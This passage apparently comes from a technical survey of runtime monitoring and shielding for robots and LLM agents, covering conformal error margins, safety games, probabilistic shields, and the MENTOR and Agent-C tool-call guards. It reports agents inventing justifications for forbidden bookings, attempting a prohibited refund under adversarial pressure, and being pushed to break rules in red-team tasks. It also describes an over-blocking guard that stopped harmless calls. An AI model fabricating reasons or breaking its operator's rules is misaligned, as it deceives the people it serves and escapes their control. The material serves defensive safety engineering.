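For the cart, suppose the forecast made at 0 seconds gave distances of 2.3, 1.8, 1.6 and 1.7 m for the next four seconds. The forecast robustness was 0.6 m and the true value was 0.4 m, so the forecast was 0.2 m too high. The engineer collects 99 such errors and chooses δ = 0.05. The rank is ⌈100 × 0.95⌉ = 95, so C is the 95th smallest error, which we take to be 0.35 m. On a new run with a forecast robustness of 0.6 m, the monitor subtracts 0.35 m and gets 0.25 m, so it does not warn. If the forecast robustness is only 0.3 m, the result is −0.05 m and the monitor warns, even though the forecast shows the cart keeping its distance.

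A counting argument explains the choice of the 95th error. If the new run comes from the same source as the 99 calibration runs, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Only five of those places lie above the 95th calibration error, so the forecast is too optimistic by more than C at most 5% of the time. This bound holds however bad the forecaster is, but a bad forecaster produces a large C and therefore many warnings.

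With δ = 0.05, the method needs at least 19 calibration runs. With 18, C would be the 19th smallest of 18 errors, which doesn't exist, so C is infinite and the monitor warns on every run.

Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated F-16 aircraft that must not drop below 750 metres in the next two seconds. They used 5,680 calibration runs and δ = 0.05. The error stayed within C in 96 of 100 test runs, and no run that the monitor passed broke the rule. They also tested the method in a driving simulator, with 200 calibration runs, on two controllers that had to keep a car near the centre of its lane. One of the 100 test runs with the first controller passed the check but broke the rule, and none did with the second.

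This version gives one margin for the whole rule, so a warning doesn't show the operator which part of the rule is in danger. A second version puts a margin on the predicted state at every future step and calculates the worst robustness within those margins. It can identify the step and measurement at risk, but it divides the allowed failure rate δ among the steps. For the aircraft's 200 steps, each step is allowed a failure rate of 0.05/200, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. The driving test had far too few runs for this version.

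The order of adding an error margin and taking a minimum also matters when a monitor estimates the present from images. In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) built two monitors for rules about the recent past. The *rolling* monitor estimates the current values, adds an error margin and then takes the minimum over its stored history. The *semantic* monitor estimates the minimum directly and then adds the margin. When they extended one rule from the last 2 images to the last 17 in a simulated pedestrian crossing, the rolling monitor's margin grew from 0.21 to 2.25, but the semantic monitor's grew only from 0.33 to 0.56.

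### What the 95% covers

The 95% guarantee holds on average over runs drawn the same way as the calibration runs. It does not mean that when a monitor raises no alarm in a particular case, it has a 95% chance of being right, and it does not apply to dangerous moments taken alone.

Suppose that in one run out of 100, somebody steps out from behind a stack of pallets and the forecaster fails to predict it. The guarantee allows an error above C in five runs out of every 100, so the monitor can miss every one of these incidents and still meet its target. The calibration runs won't reveal the problem either. There is a 37% chance that none of the 99 contains such an incident. If one or two do, their errors are probably among the four largest, and C doesn't depend on how large those are.

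Hoxha and colleagues' results on recorded traffic from Waymo, the self-driving car company, show how large the difference can be. Both monitors had a 90% target and met it on every rule. The figures below are for one safety-critical rule, which held at 96% of moments. "Random moment" means the guarantee covers one randomly chosen moment in each run, and "whole run" means it covers all moments in a run at once.

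| Monitor and guarantee | Margin | Moments certified as safe | Violating moments certified as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic, random moment | 2.11 | 85.0% | 31.9% |
| Rolling, random moment | 2.25 | 71.9% | 10.4% |
| Semantic, whole run | 6.02 | 52.0% | 0% |
| Rolling, whole run | 5.29 | 46.1% | 0% |

With the weaker guarantee, the semantic monitor certified nearly a third of violations as safe. Because violations were rare, 98.5% of its certificates were still correct. The stronger guarantee removed the false certificates in the test by making the margin almost three times as wide, but the monitor then did not certify about 46% of the safe moments.

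When a monitor checks repeatedly, a 5% risk per check adds up over a shift. To cover the whole run, the engineer has to take the largest error from each calibration run and rank those errors.

Another way to limit missed warnings is to calibrate the monitor on dangerous runs alone. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) tune warning systems so that less than a chosen share ε of unsafe situations passes without an alert. They need as few as 1/ε examples. For the cart, an engineer could collect 19 runs in which it came too close and set the warning threshold just high enough to catch all of them. By the same counting argument, the probability that the monitor would miss a twentieth such run is at most 1 in 20.

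This is the guarantee that a safety engineer usually wants, but the examples are hard to get. If one run in 100 is dangerous, collecting 19 dangerous runs takes about 1,900 runs, so Luo and colleagues use a simulator. The threshold can also be so cautious that it causes many false alarms. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) reduces false alarms by also using safe runs. In tests with a simulated quadcopter and 25 unsafe runs, this method gave fewer false alarms than calibrating on only the safe or only the unsafe runs, with the same limit on missed dangers. That limit can't go below 1/(N+1) for N unsafe runs, or about 4% here. The limit is again an average, now over dangers like the recorded ones, so if all 19 of the cart's incidents involve people walking, it may not hold for somebody on a forklift.

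### When deployment differs from calibration

Calibration runs often come from a simulator or from the factory as it was last month. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to deployment runs that differ from the calibration runs by a limited amount. One of its measures of the difference is total variation distance, the largest gap between any event's probability in calibration and its probability in deployment. If the distance is at most 0.03, an incident that happens in 1% of calibration runs can happen in at most 4% of deployment runs.

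For this measure, the rank of the error that sets C becomes ⌈(n+1)(1−δ+ε)⌉, where ε is now the largest shift allowed. In effect, the method assumes that the worst may happen in a share ε of the runs, so the remaining errors have to fit into δ − ε. With 99 calibration runs and δ = 0.05, this gives:

| Allowed shift ε | Error that sets the margin |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95th smallest |
| 0.01 | 96th smallest |
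| 0.03 | 98th smallest |
| 0.04 | 99th smallest, the largest one |
| 0.05 or more | No finite margin, however many runs there are |

In the last row, the monitor warns on every run. Even before that, the margin depends on the one or two largest forecast errors in the calibration set, which can be far larger than the rest.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on a simulated swarm of five drones flying among 14 obstacles. The drones' reference speed was 6 in the calibration runs and 5.9 in deployment. The rule required one drone to reach its goal while avoiding the ground and the obstacles. They set δ to 0.2 and estimated a shift of 0.172, which moved the margin from the 401st to the 487th smallest error in 500 calibration runs. Over 50 repetitions, the share of test runs within the margin was typically above the 80% target. For a second rule, which also required the drone to stay in contact with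 an observer on the ground, the ordinary method fell short of the target.

A change in speed of less than 2% thus produced a shift of 0.172. That was tolerable only because the target was 80%. At a target of 95%, it would leave no finite margin. Replacing the language model that drives a factory's cart, or moving a walkway, could easily cause a larger shift.

The size of the shift is also hard to know. Zhao and colleagues estimated it from runs under deployment conditions, which a new system doesn't have yet. They acknowledge this and treat ε as a setting that makes the monitor more or less cautious. The guarantee holds only if ε is at least as large as the actual shift.

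They also compared three forecasters at a target of 70%, using 100 test runs each. The share of runs within the margin was 78% for a recurrent network, 69% for a convolutional network and 87% for a transformer. The convolutional network missed the target by one run, which is well within chance and so is not evidence against the guarantee. The transformer's 87% does not make it the best choice, because its forecasts were the least accurate, so it needed the widest margin and gave the least informative results.

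If some deployment runs are available, an engineer can instead give more weight to the calibration runs that resemble them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) do this in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* for learned STL rules that sort trajectories into two classes. Weighting makes better use of the calibration runs, but it can't account for a hazard that appears in none of them.

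### What the monitor costs to run

Calculating robustness takes little computing time. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) describes a software library that generates robustness monitors from STL formulas and connects them to common robotics software. On a desktop computer, the slowest configuration took about 0.5 milliseconds per reading, which is 0.5% of the time available for a sensor that reports ten times a second. A C++ version was roughly ten times faster than the Python version on rules with time windows of 100 to 1 million steps.

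The monitor can handle long windows quickly because it doesn't have to search the whole window for the minimum each time. When a new distance reading is lower than some earlier ones, the monitor can delete those earlier readings because they can never be the minimum again.

RTAMT automatically rewrites rules about the future as rules about the past, so it would report on `G[0,4s](distance > 1)` four seconds late. In Reelay, an engineer would have to rewrite R4 this way by hand. Forecasting removes the wait, but the forecaster takes time to run. Subtracting C takes almost no time. In the test with five drones, Zhao and colleagues needed about 23 seconds to calibrate the version with a single margin and 0.05 seconds to check a run, not counting the forecast. A version that puts a margin on every predicted position took about 3 seconds per check, which is too slow for a cart that has to react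 within four seconds.

Engineers can sometimes get an early warning without a statistical forecast by monitoring a robot's plan. Yamaguchi and colleagues gave a simulated household robot one rule for the whole system, to keep its distance from obstacles, and separate rules for its perception, planner and controller. When they made the planner produce wrong waypoints, the robot hit a desk. The planner broke its rule before the robot broke the system's rule, because the planned path came too close to the desk before the robot did. This works only when the monitor can access the plan and the obstacle is on its map.

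### Margins in different units

Suppose the cart must stay more than 1 m from people and drive slower than 0.5 m/s. In one run, the margins are 0.4 m and 0.1 m/s. The robustness of an "and" is the smaller margin, here 0.1, but choosing the smaller one means comparing metres with metres per second. If the engineer records speed in centimetres per second, the margins become 0.4 and 10, and the robustness becomes 0.4. Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic*, note that such a combined value has no direct physical meaning, and that standard STL has this limitation too. The verdict stays the same because changing the units never changes a margin's sign.

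The size of the margin affects prediction. Suppose that in nearly all calibration runs the speed margin is smaller than the distance margin, and that speed forecasts are rarely wrong by more than 0.05. C is then about 0.05. In a run where the distance margin is smaller, the monitor allows for an error of only 5 cm, although distance forecasts can be wrong by 35 cm. The average guarantee still holds because such runs are rare.

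The usual remedy is to divide each margin by the range of its quantity. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) gives the example of a robot whose position must be above 5, on a scale from 0 to 10, and whose battery must be above 30%. At position 6, the robustness is 1 whether the battery is at 31% or 100%. After division by the ranges, the position margin is 0.1 and the battery margin is 0.7 at full charge but 0.01 at 31%, so the battery determines the robustness when its charge is at 31%.

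Each quantity should be scaled by its own range. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) gives the example of a rule that a car's speed stays below 50 or its engine exceeds 2,700 revolutions per minute. The robustness is 45, which comes from the speed and is close to the maximum speed margin of 50. Dividing it by 2,100, the largest possible engine margin, gives about 0.02 and makes a comfortable margin look small. Even with the right ranges, equal scaled margins don't mean equal danger. Using up a tenth of the battery's range is usually harmless, but using up a tenth of the distance range may bring the cart into contact with a person.

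The monitor can issue a warning without the comparison. In one version of their method, Zhao and colleagues divide each forecasting error by the largest error for that quantity in a separate set of runs. They then rank the calibration runs by their largest scaled error. Suppose the largest errors in the separate set are 0.4 m for distance and 0.05 m/s for speed, and the ranking gives C = 0.9. The monitor subtracts 0.36 m from the distance margin and 0.045 m/s from the speed margin, and warns if either result is zero or negative.

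Scaling doesn't help with propositions that have no useful margin, such as whether a gate is open or a backup has finished. Many rules for agents that use software tools consist entirely of such propositions, and for those rules the robustness adds nothing to the verdict. The method is better suited to distances, speeds and temperatures, which usually approach a limit gradually enough for a forecast to show it.

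## Shielding: blocking actions that could lead to harm

A shield blocks or replaces any action after which the agent could no longer be certain of preventing harm. It considers what could happen, whereas forecasts and Markov chains estimate how likely a violation is. ProbGuard can also stop an agent, but it has to estimate what the agent will do next. A shield doesn't, because it controls which of the agent's actions go through. But it does need a model of what the people and machines around the agent can do in response, and how quickly.

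### A game between the agent and its environment

Engineers build a shield by solving a *safety game*. In each round, the agent picks an action and the environment responds, and together they determine the next state. The agent loses if the game ever reaches an unsafe state. Treating the environment as an opponent is a simple way to cover every possible response, even though the environment is not hostile.

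Let Safe be the set of states in which no harm is happening. The states from which the agent can avoid harm forever form the *winning region* W:

```
CPre(X) = all states in which some agent action keeps
          every environment reply inside X

W = νX.(Safe ∩ CPre(X))
```

The symbol ∩ means the states that belong to both sets, and ν means "greatest fixpoint", here the largest set X that equals Safe ∩ CPre(X). To find it, a program starts with X = Safe and removes every state where, whatever the agent does, the environment has a reply that leads outside X. Other states may have depended on the ones it removed, so it repeats this step with the smaller set until there are no more states to remove. The remaining states form W, and the shield permits an action only if every reply to it leads to a state in W.

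### Why the shield keeps an empty conveyor switched off

Suppose the conveyor's belt takes 2 seconds to stop, its gate has no lock, and a person needs 1 second to get from the gate to the belt. In each one-second round of the game, the agent chooses `run` or `stop`, and a person can stay put or move one place, from outside to the gate, from the gate to the belt, or back. If the belt is running when the agent chooses `stop`, it is still slowing down one round later.

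| | Nobody at the gate or belt | Person at the gate | Person at the belt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belt stopped | In W | In W | In W |
| Belt slowing | In W | In W | Harm |
| Belt running | In W, if the agent stops it now | Lost | Harm |

Two of the nine states are harmful. The first round of elimination removes one more, in which the belt is running and a person is standing at the gate. Nobody is hurt yet, but even if the agent immediately commands the belt to stop, it will still be moving when the person reaches it. The second round removes nothing, so W contains the remaining six states.

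Suppose the cell is empty and the agent tries to start the belt. Somebody may come to the gate during the next second, which would put the game in the lost state, so the shield blocks the start. R1 allows it because nobody is inside. R2 and R3 also allow it if a worker has cleared the cell and the latest scan found nobody. A monitor for R4 would report a violation only when the person reached the belt.

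In this cell the shield never permits a start, because the next person could always be a second away. Software can't fix this fault in the machine. A belt that stops within 1 second would fix it, and so would a lock on the gate. With a lock, the shield would permit a start only when the gate was locked and the cell was empty, and would forbid unlocking the gate until the belt had stopped. An engineer should round stopping times up and walking times down, because somebody in a hurry may need only half a second.

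This game assumes that the shield knows at once where everybody is. Researchers have also designed shields for delayed observations and for partial observation.

### From a temporal formula to a shield

The conveyor game above contains no history, but a shield can take history into account. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) translates the temporal rule into one automaton and uses a second to describe what the environment can do. Each state of the resulting game is a pair of states, one from each automaton. To enforce R2, the first automaton needs to track only whether the gate has stayed closed since somebody cleared the cell.

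Their worked example is a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The game for this small problem has 602 states. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres, which could raise the level from 93 to 99 litres, or from 94 to 100, and the level must stay below 100. As with the conveyor, the shield blocks an action that breaks no rule at the time, because the agent cannot undo it quickly enough.

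Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield always leaves the agent at least one permitted action. They also prove that it interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some behaviour the model allows could then cause a violation.

Both results depend on the model of the environment. If somebody does something that the model rules out, such as climbing the fence, the agent is counted as having won the game. This is reasonable in the proof, since no shield's guarantee can hold once the model's assumptions are broken. In operation, however, a shield built this way would permit every action from then on. An engineer should change this part of the construction so that the shield stops the machine when the model turns out to be wrong.

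### Listing safe actions or correcting a chosen one

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put a shield. A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before each choice. A *post-posed* shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the chosen action only if it is unsafe. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) derives both from the same solution of the game, so the two shields permit the same actions.

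A preemptive shield keeps the agent from proposing actions that it can't take, but the agent must be able to read the list of safe actions. A post-posed shield works with any existing agent, which needn't be designed for it. Its weakness is that the basic construction replaces an unsafe action with an arbitrary safe one. If the shield silently replaces `run` with `stop`, a language model may carry on as if the belt were moving and report that it has cleared the jam. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the agent submit a ranked list, from which the shield takes the first safe action. For a language model, an error message that explains the refusal is probably better still.

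### Allowing a small risk

A safety game treats a one-in-a-million accident like a certain one, and a shield built from it may block nearly everything. *Probabilistic shields* allow some risk. They use a *Markov decision process*, which is a Markov chain whose probabilities also depend on the agent's action. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as the probability of a violation within the next k steps if the agent takes that action and then always picks the safest one available. Their shield permits action a if

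```
δ × risk(a) ≤ lowest risk of any available action
```

where δ lies between 0 and 1. With δ = 1 only the safest actions pass, and smaller values allow more. The safest action always passes, so the agent is never left without one.

This rule would not let the conveyor start unless δ is 0, in which case the shield blocks nothing. Keeping the belt stopped has zero risk, so with any higher δ the shield blocks every action with a positive risk. An engineer would have to use Könighofer and colleagues' other version, which permits every action with a risk of at most λ and falls back on the safest action if none qualifies.

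That version can accumulate a lot of risk. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each second that somebody comes to the unlocked gate, and everybody who comes walks straight to the belt. The risk of running the belt for another second is then 1 in 10,000, because it is calculated as if the agent will stop the belt immediately afterwards. With λ = 1 in 1,000, the shield lets the belt keep running every second. After an hour, the probability that somebody has reached the moving belt is about 30%.

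*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that the common relative shields have the same defect, and proves that no shield can always enforce a limit on the probability of harm without interfering with agents that already stay within it. Suppose a fair coin toss puts the agent in one of two rooms. Each room offers a harmless action and one that certainly causes harm, and the overall probability of harm may be at most 50%. An agent that takes the harmful action in only one of the rooms stays within the limit. But the shield sees only the room the agent is in. If it permits the harmful action in both rooms, an agent can take it in both and cause harm every time. If it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with an agent that takes it only there and was therefore within the limit.

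Heck and colleagues therefore give up some permissiveness. Their safe shields track earlier choices, because whether a risky step is acceptable can depend on the risks the agent has already taken. In their experiments, a shield built on worst-case assumptions about everything it couldn't observe permitted the same actions as an ordinary safety game. Shields built up from recorded histories permitted significantly more actions with the same guarantee, but can require many histories.

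The probabilities in all these calculations have to be known or estimated. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that many shielding methods assume full knowledge of the part of the environment that matters for safety. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead updates the shield from new data as the agent works. The agent then has to try some actions that the current shield would block, which gives up some safety to gain knowledge. For the conveyor, an engineer could count gate openings while the belt stands still, although people may behave differently around a moving belt.

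### Computing a shield while the agent runs

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary, so solving the whole game in advance quickly becomes impractical. Most of the computation is also spent on states that the agent never visits. Könighofer and colleagues' *online* shield analyses only the states that the agent could reach soon, and it does so between decisions. For example, a service robot travelling down a corridor doesn't have to choose a direction until it reaches the end. Meanwhile, the shield calculates the risk of each direction, taking into account where everybody else may have moved by then. If there is time, it updates the result using their actual movements.

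They tested this on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which a snake can change direction only at crossings. Looking up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second even in the worst case. Looking 20 steps ahead took about 3 seconds at worst, and close to 30 steps took minutes. In an earlier study of a comparable problem, a shield that looked only ten steps ahead took about six hours to compute in advance.

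A simple learning agent won 96 of 100 games with the shield and 54 without it. But agents can come to depend on a shield. In another experiment, an agent trained without a shield won 870 of 1,000 unshielded games, while one trained with a shield won only 698. Both won more than 900 when they played with a shield.

Online shielding has no guaranteed maximum computing time, so Könighofer and colleagues recommend it only where the agent can safely wait. For example, a conveyor can safely wait for a decision while stopped, but not while it is running and someone is walking through the gate. The limited horizon can also make the shield intervene too late. If the shield checks only five seconds ahead and a loaded cart needs eight seconds to stop, the shield may let the cart speed up until braking can no longer prevent a collision.

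### What a shield can and cannot refuse

A shield controls the agent's moves in the game but not the environment's, and this limits the rules it can enforce. It can refuse a `start` command, but it cannot stop a person from entering or time from passing.

| Rule | What the shield can do | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is inside when the belt starts (R1) | Refuse `start` | A correct `person_inside` label |
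| Nobody ever enters the cell | Nothing, unless it controls a lock | People staying out |
| The belt stops within 1 s of the gate opening (R4) | Send `stop`, or refuse the start | A fast enough brake |
| An export needs consent from the last 24 hours | Refuse the export | An accurate clock |
| A confirmation follows every refund | Refuse to end the session | The agent sending the confirmation |

A shield can enforce many rules that look unenforceable if it acts earlier. For example, it can refuse to start a belt that is too slow to satisfy R4, since it cannot make that belt comply once the gate is open.

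Refusing an action can also cause harm. If a household agent has left a tap running, a safeguard that blocks every proposed action also blocks turning the tap off, and the kitchen floods. In the game, doing nothing is one of the agent's actions, and the shield must check it like any other. The shield therefore has to send `stop` to the running belt itself, on its own timer, because a language model that takes ten seconds to answer may not propose anything in time.

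### When no safe action is left

An agent always has a safe action inside W, but it can still end up outside W if it starts there, if a wrong label hides the true state, or if a person moves faster than the model allows. If the belt is running and somebody is at the gate, Könighofer and colleagues' fallback would choose the action with the lowest risk, which is sensible but no longer guarantees safety.

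A safer design always keeps a safe fallback available. In *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019) combine a capable but unverified controller with a simpler *backup controller*. The backup has a *high assurance region*, a set of states from which it can satisfy the rule forever. Each of these states includes the state of the temporal monitor, so the region can depend on what has already happened. For the cart that brings tools to the conveyor, the region could be a marked parking bay where nobody walks.

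The cart can leave the bay, but only with a checked way back. At every time step, the system does the following:

1. It asks the main controller for a sequence of future commands.
2. It simulates them and runs the monitor on the result.
3. If the simulated cart returns to the bay without breaking the rule, the system carries out the first command and stores the rest.
4. If not, it carries out the commands stored at the previous step and then hands over to the backup controller for good.

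Any mistake the main controller makes in step 1 is tolerable because the previous step already produced a route that passed the check.

The simple version assumes the cart moves exactly as simulated, and a second version allows for limited disturbances. The second would have to count a person stepping into the aisle as a disturbance, which makes it much harder to find a route that always works. The engineer also has to find a region that is safe forever, which for a conveyor is a standstill. A software agent halfway through moving customer records between databases may have no such region unless somebody has built a way to reverse the move.

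A backup must be able to act without help. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to an audible warning, just as a language model cannot respond to a warning in its prompt until it has finished its previous answer.

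### MENTOR: a shield built from a manual

Companies often have written procedures for the work they give to software agents, but no model of the environment. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, turn such a manual into a shield. Their example covers business travel. The agent must check the distance before any booking, it may not book a flight for less than 500 km, and it may book business class only if the traveller has an urgent reason and economy is full. In simplified form, the first two rules and the task itself become:

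```
(not booked) W distance_checked
G(distance_small → G(not flight_booked))
F booking_confirmed
```

These apply to each route separately, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago does not permit a booking to Montreal.

Three language-model agents do the translation. A translator writes the formulas, and an evaluator writes example runs and marks which ones follow the manual. An ordinary program then lists the runs on which the formulas and the evaluator disagree. The translator revises the formulas or contests the evaluator's verdict, and an orchestrator settles any remaining disagreements. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't prove the translation correct. They used Claude Opus 5 for the whole process, so the translator and the evaluator may misread an ambiguous rule in the same way.

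MENTOR then converts the formulas into a game. The agent chooses a tool call, and the environment determines the call's result, such as a distance above or below 500 km. Each state contains the requirements that the rest of the run must satisfy, much as in TRAC. In every state, MENTOR marks the calls that would make a violation unavoidable and the calls that bring the agent closer to completing its duties. Ending the session counts as unsafe while the booking is outstanding.

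The game doesn't cover the values the agent passes to a tool. MENTOR handles these with an *SMT solver*, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of constraints and finds some if they exist. If the agent requests business class without an urgent reason, the shield blocks the call and suggests the same booking in economy. This suggestion matters because agents without a shield often invented an urgent reason when the booking system prompted them for one.

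MENTOR can give its advice as text, for example by telling the agent to check the distance first. With open models, it can also change the probabilities of the next token, so that the model cannot write the name of a forbidden tool and is more likely to write the name of a useful one. Text advice worked better for models that follow it. Llama 3.1, a small older model, sometimes did not follow the advice, and it did better with changed probabilities on two of the three benchmarks.

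Anand and colleagues tested MENTOR on eight domains from three benchmarks. They ran each task five times and mainly report the share of tasks in which all five runs succeeded. The table shows results for the four domains of MANTRA, a benchmark for following procedures, when MENTOR gives advice as text.

| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini alone | With MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | With MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
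| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| τ²-retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| τ²-airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

Each figure has a standard error of about five to eight percentage points, so the smaller gains could be due to chance, but all eight are in the same direction. The gains were larger for weak models. On the two domains of AgentOrca, a benchmark of banking and healthcare tasks, Llama 3.1 rose from 0% to 76% and 85% with text advice, but only to 43% and 59% when MENTOR changed the model's word probabilities.

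Anand and colleagues found that the scoring in SOP-Bench, the third benchmark, ignores the values that agents pass to tools. It had counted many runs as successful even though the agents registered patients with details that contradicted their own lookups. Such contradictions occurred in 68% of the "successful" patient-intake runs by Qwen3 without a shield and in none with MENTOR's text advice.

Much of the benefit of shielding comes from telling the agent what it can do instead of the blocked action. In one flight-booking task, DynaGuard, which uses a language model to judge each call, blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, and the agent never booked anything. AgentSpec blocked a forbidden business-class request in 13 of 20 runs, but in five of those the agent then booked no flight.

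MENTOR made agents more consistent but did not always increase the range of tasks they could complete. With GPT-5.4 mini in the Sneaky Sasquatch domain, the share of tasks that succeeded in at least one of five runs fell from 95% to 86%, a difference of four tasks. The drop may be chance, but a wrong rule would also cause it by blocking the correct solution in every run. Results depended even more on which model turned text into labels. In the same domain, Qwen3 succeeded in all three runs on 80% of tasks when GPT-4.1 produced the labels, and on 2% when Llama 3.1 did. The duty to finish also had a limit in the MANTRA tests, where the shield let the agent end the session after 25 calls even with duties outstanding.

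MENTOR models only the order of the agent's own calls and their results, as a game in which the environment moves only when the agent calls a tool. Suppose a conveyor's manual requires a clear scan before every start. The game has no move in which somebody walks in after the scan, so the shield permits the start. Leaving out such changes is harmless when the agent looks up the distance between two cities, which stays the same, but dangerous when the conveyor's cell has an unlocked gate that someone could walk through.

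### Agent-C: checking a call as the model writes it

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that checks each tool call before it runs. An engineer writes rules such as "before reading an order, the agent must have identified the customer who owns it". Once the language model has written a complete call, Agent-C reads the relevant facts from the tools' databases, adds the call to the trace, and uses an SMT solver to check whether the run can still satisfy the rules. The call goes ahead if it can. Otherwise, Agent-C deletes the call back to the name of the tool, and the model writes another. This requires access to the model's word probabilities, so with commercial models Agent-C instead discards the whole answer and prompts the model again. If the model hasn't produced an acceptable call after a set number of attempts,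 the agent receives an error message.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench's customer-service tasks and on 34 tasks of their own in which a user tries to get the agent to break the rules. The table shows the results for the 115 ordinary and 17 adversarial shop tasks. Each cell gives the figure without Agent-C, then with it.

| Agent | Followed the rules | Also completed the task | Caused the intended harm in adversarial tasks |
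|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% | 13.7% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% | 29.4% → 0% |
| GPT-5 | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% | 3.9% → 0% |

In one adversarial task, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund although its instructions forbade it, but refused when it ran with Agent-C.

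The 100% in the second column is expected, because Kamath and colleagues prove that Agent-C allows only calls that keep the run consistent with the written rules. A lower figure would point to a programming error or a gap in the rules. The completion figures are more informative, because a shield that blocked everything would also follow every rule. Completion rose for all three agents, but Qwen3-32B completed slightly fewer airline tasks with Agent-C (35.8%) than with AgentSpec (38.7%). Agent-C also increased that model's average time per ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds, and the researchers allowed the solver up to two minutes for a check. A conveyor can wait two minutes to start, but a `stop` command should bypass the solver.

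Agent-C has more information about the world than MENTOR does, because it reads the current state just before each call. A function that reads the gate switch would give R1 or R3 fresh information. But Kamath and colleagues assume that only the agent's tools change this state, and the trace gains an entry only when the agent calls a tool. If a worker opens and closes the gate between two calls, as in run B, the trace doesn't show it. An engineer could fix this by having the gate's electronics keep a record of any opening until somebody presses the clearance button, and letting Agent-C read that record.

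Even then, Agent-C would start the belt in the empty cell with the unlocked gate, because its solver looks for just one continuation that satisfies the rules, such as one in which nobody comes to the gate. CPre requires every reply to be safe. An engineer can combine the two by solving the small game for the conveyor in advance and giving Agent-C the resulting rule, for example that the gate must be locked before every start.

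## Hazards that appear or vanish between the check and the action

Every check on the conveyor cell describes the moment at which a sensor took its reading. If nothing locks the gate, the cell can change before the belt moves, and a hazard can escape the check in three ways:

- A worker reaches into the cell and leaves again between two scans.
- A worker enters after the last scan, while the agent is still preparing the `start` command.
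- A worker enters after the belt has started.

Scanning more often helps catch the quick reach, and a fresh check just before the belt starts helps catch the worker who enters while the agent prepares. Once the belt is running, the cell needs a component that keeps watching the gate and can stop the belt by itself.

### Hazards that fit between two readings

Suppose a hazard lasts for a time d and a sensor takes a reading every Δ. If d is at least Δ, some reading falls within the hazard. If d is shorter, detection depends on luck. Counting from the start of the hazard, the wait until the next reading is equally likely to be anything between 0 and Δ, and the sensor catches the hazard only if the wait is no longer than d. So:

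```
P(caught) = d/Δ
P(missed) = 1 − d/Δ
```

A scanner that runs every five seconds misses 60% of two-second reaches through the gate. If it runs every 2.5 seconds, it misses 20%, and if it runs every two seconds, it misses none. Adding a second scanner that also runs every five seconds reduces the misses to 20% if its scans fall exactly halfway between those of the first. If the timing of the two scanners is unrelated, they both miss 36% of the reaches.

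The formula assumes that hazards begin at random moments, but people may adapt to the sensor. If workers learn that a scan stops the line when it finds a hand in the cell, they may wait for a scan to finish and then reach in. The scanner would then miss every two-second reach.

Under R2, a missed opening of the gate does lasting damage, just as a lost entry in the trace does. If a worker opens the gate, enters and closes it within one second, a monitor that reads the switch every five seconds misses the opening 80% of the time. The remedy suggested for Agent-C also works here, because electronics that store any opening of the gate keep a record of it long enough for any monitor to read.

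Without such electronics, a monitor can at least allow for events between readings. *Runtime Verification For Timed Event Streams With Partial Information* (Leucker, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) represents a gap by the set of all traces that could have occurred in it. As with a missing reading, the verdict on R2 may then be unknown, and a cautious controller refuses the start. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (Bartocci, 2013) discusses monitors that skip some events on purpose to save computing time, and describes ways to estimate the probability of a violation from the incomplete trace. Using such an estimate permits more starts than refusing whenever the verdict is unknown, but somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

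### How slowly the facts have to change

Furia and Rossi (2018), in *A Theory of Sampling for Continuous-time Metric Temporal Logic*, work out when a verdict on samples also holds for the continuous time between them. They assume that after any proposition changes, none changes again for at least one sampling period, so every state lasts long enough for a reading to fall within it.

This is stricter than requiring each fact to last for one period. Suppose a monitor samples once a second. Somebody presses the outside button, and the gate opens 0.3 seconds later. The button stays lit for a minute, and the gate stays open for a minute. The monitor can't miss either fact, but a single reading may show both changes at once, in which case the trace doesn't record their order, which R2 depends on.

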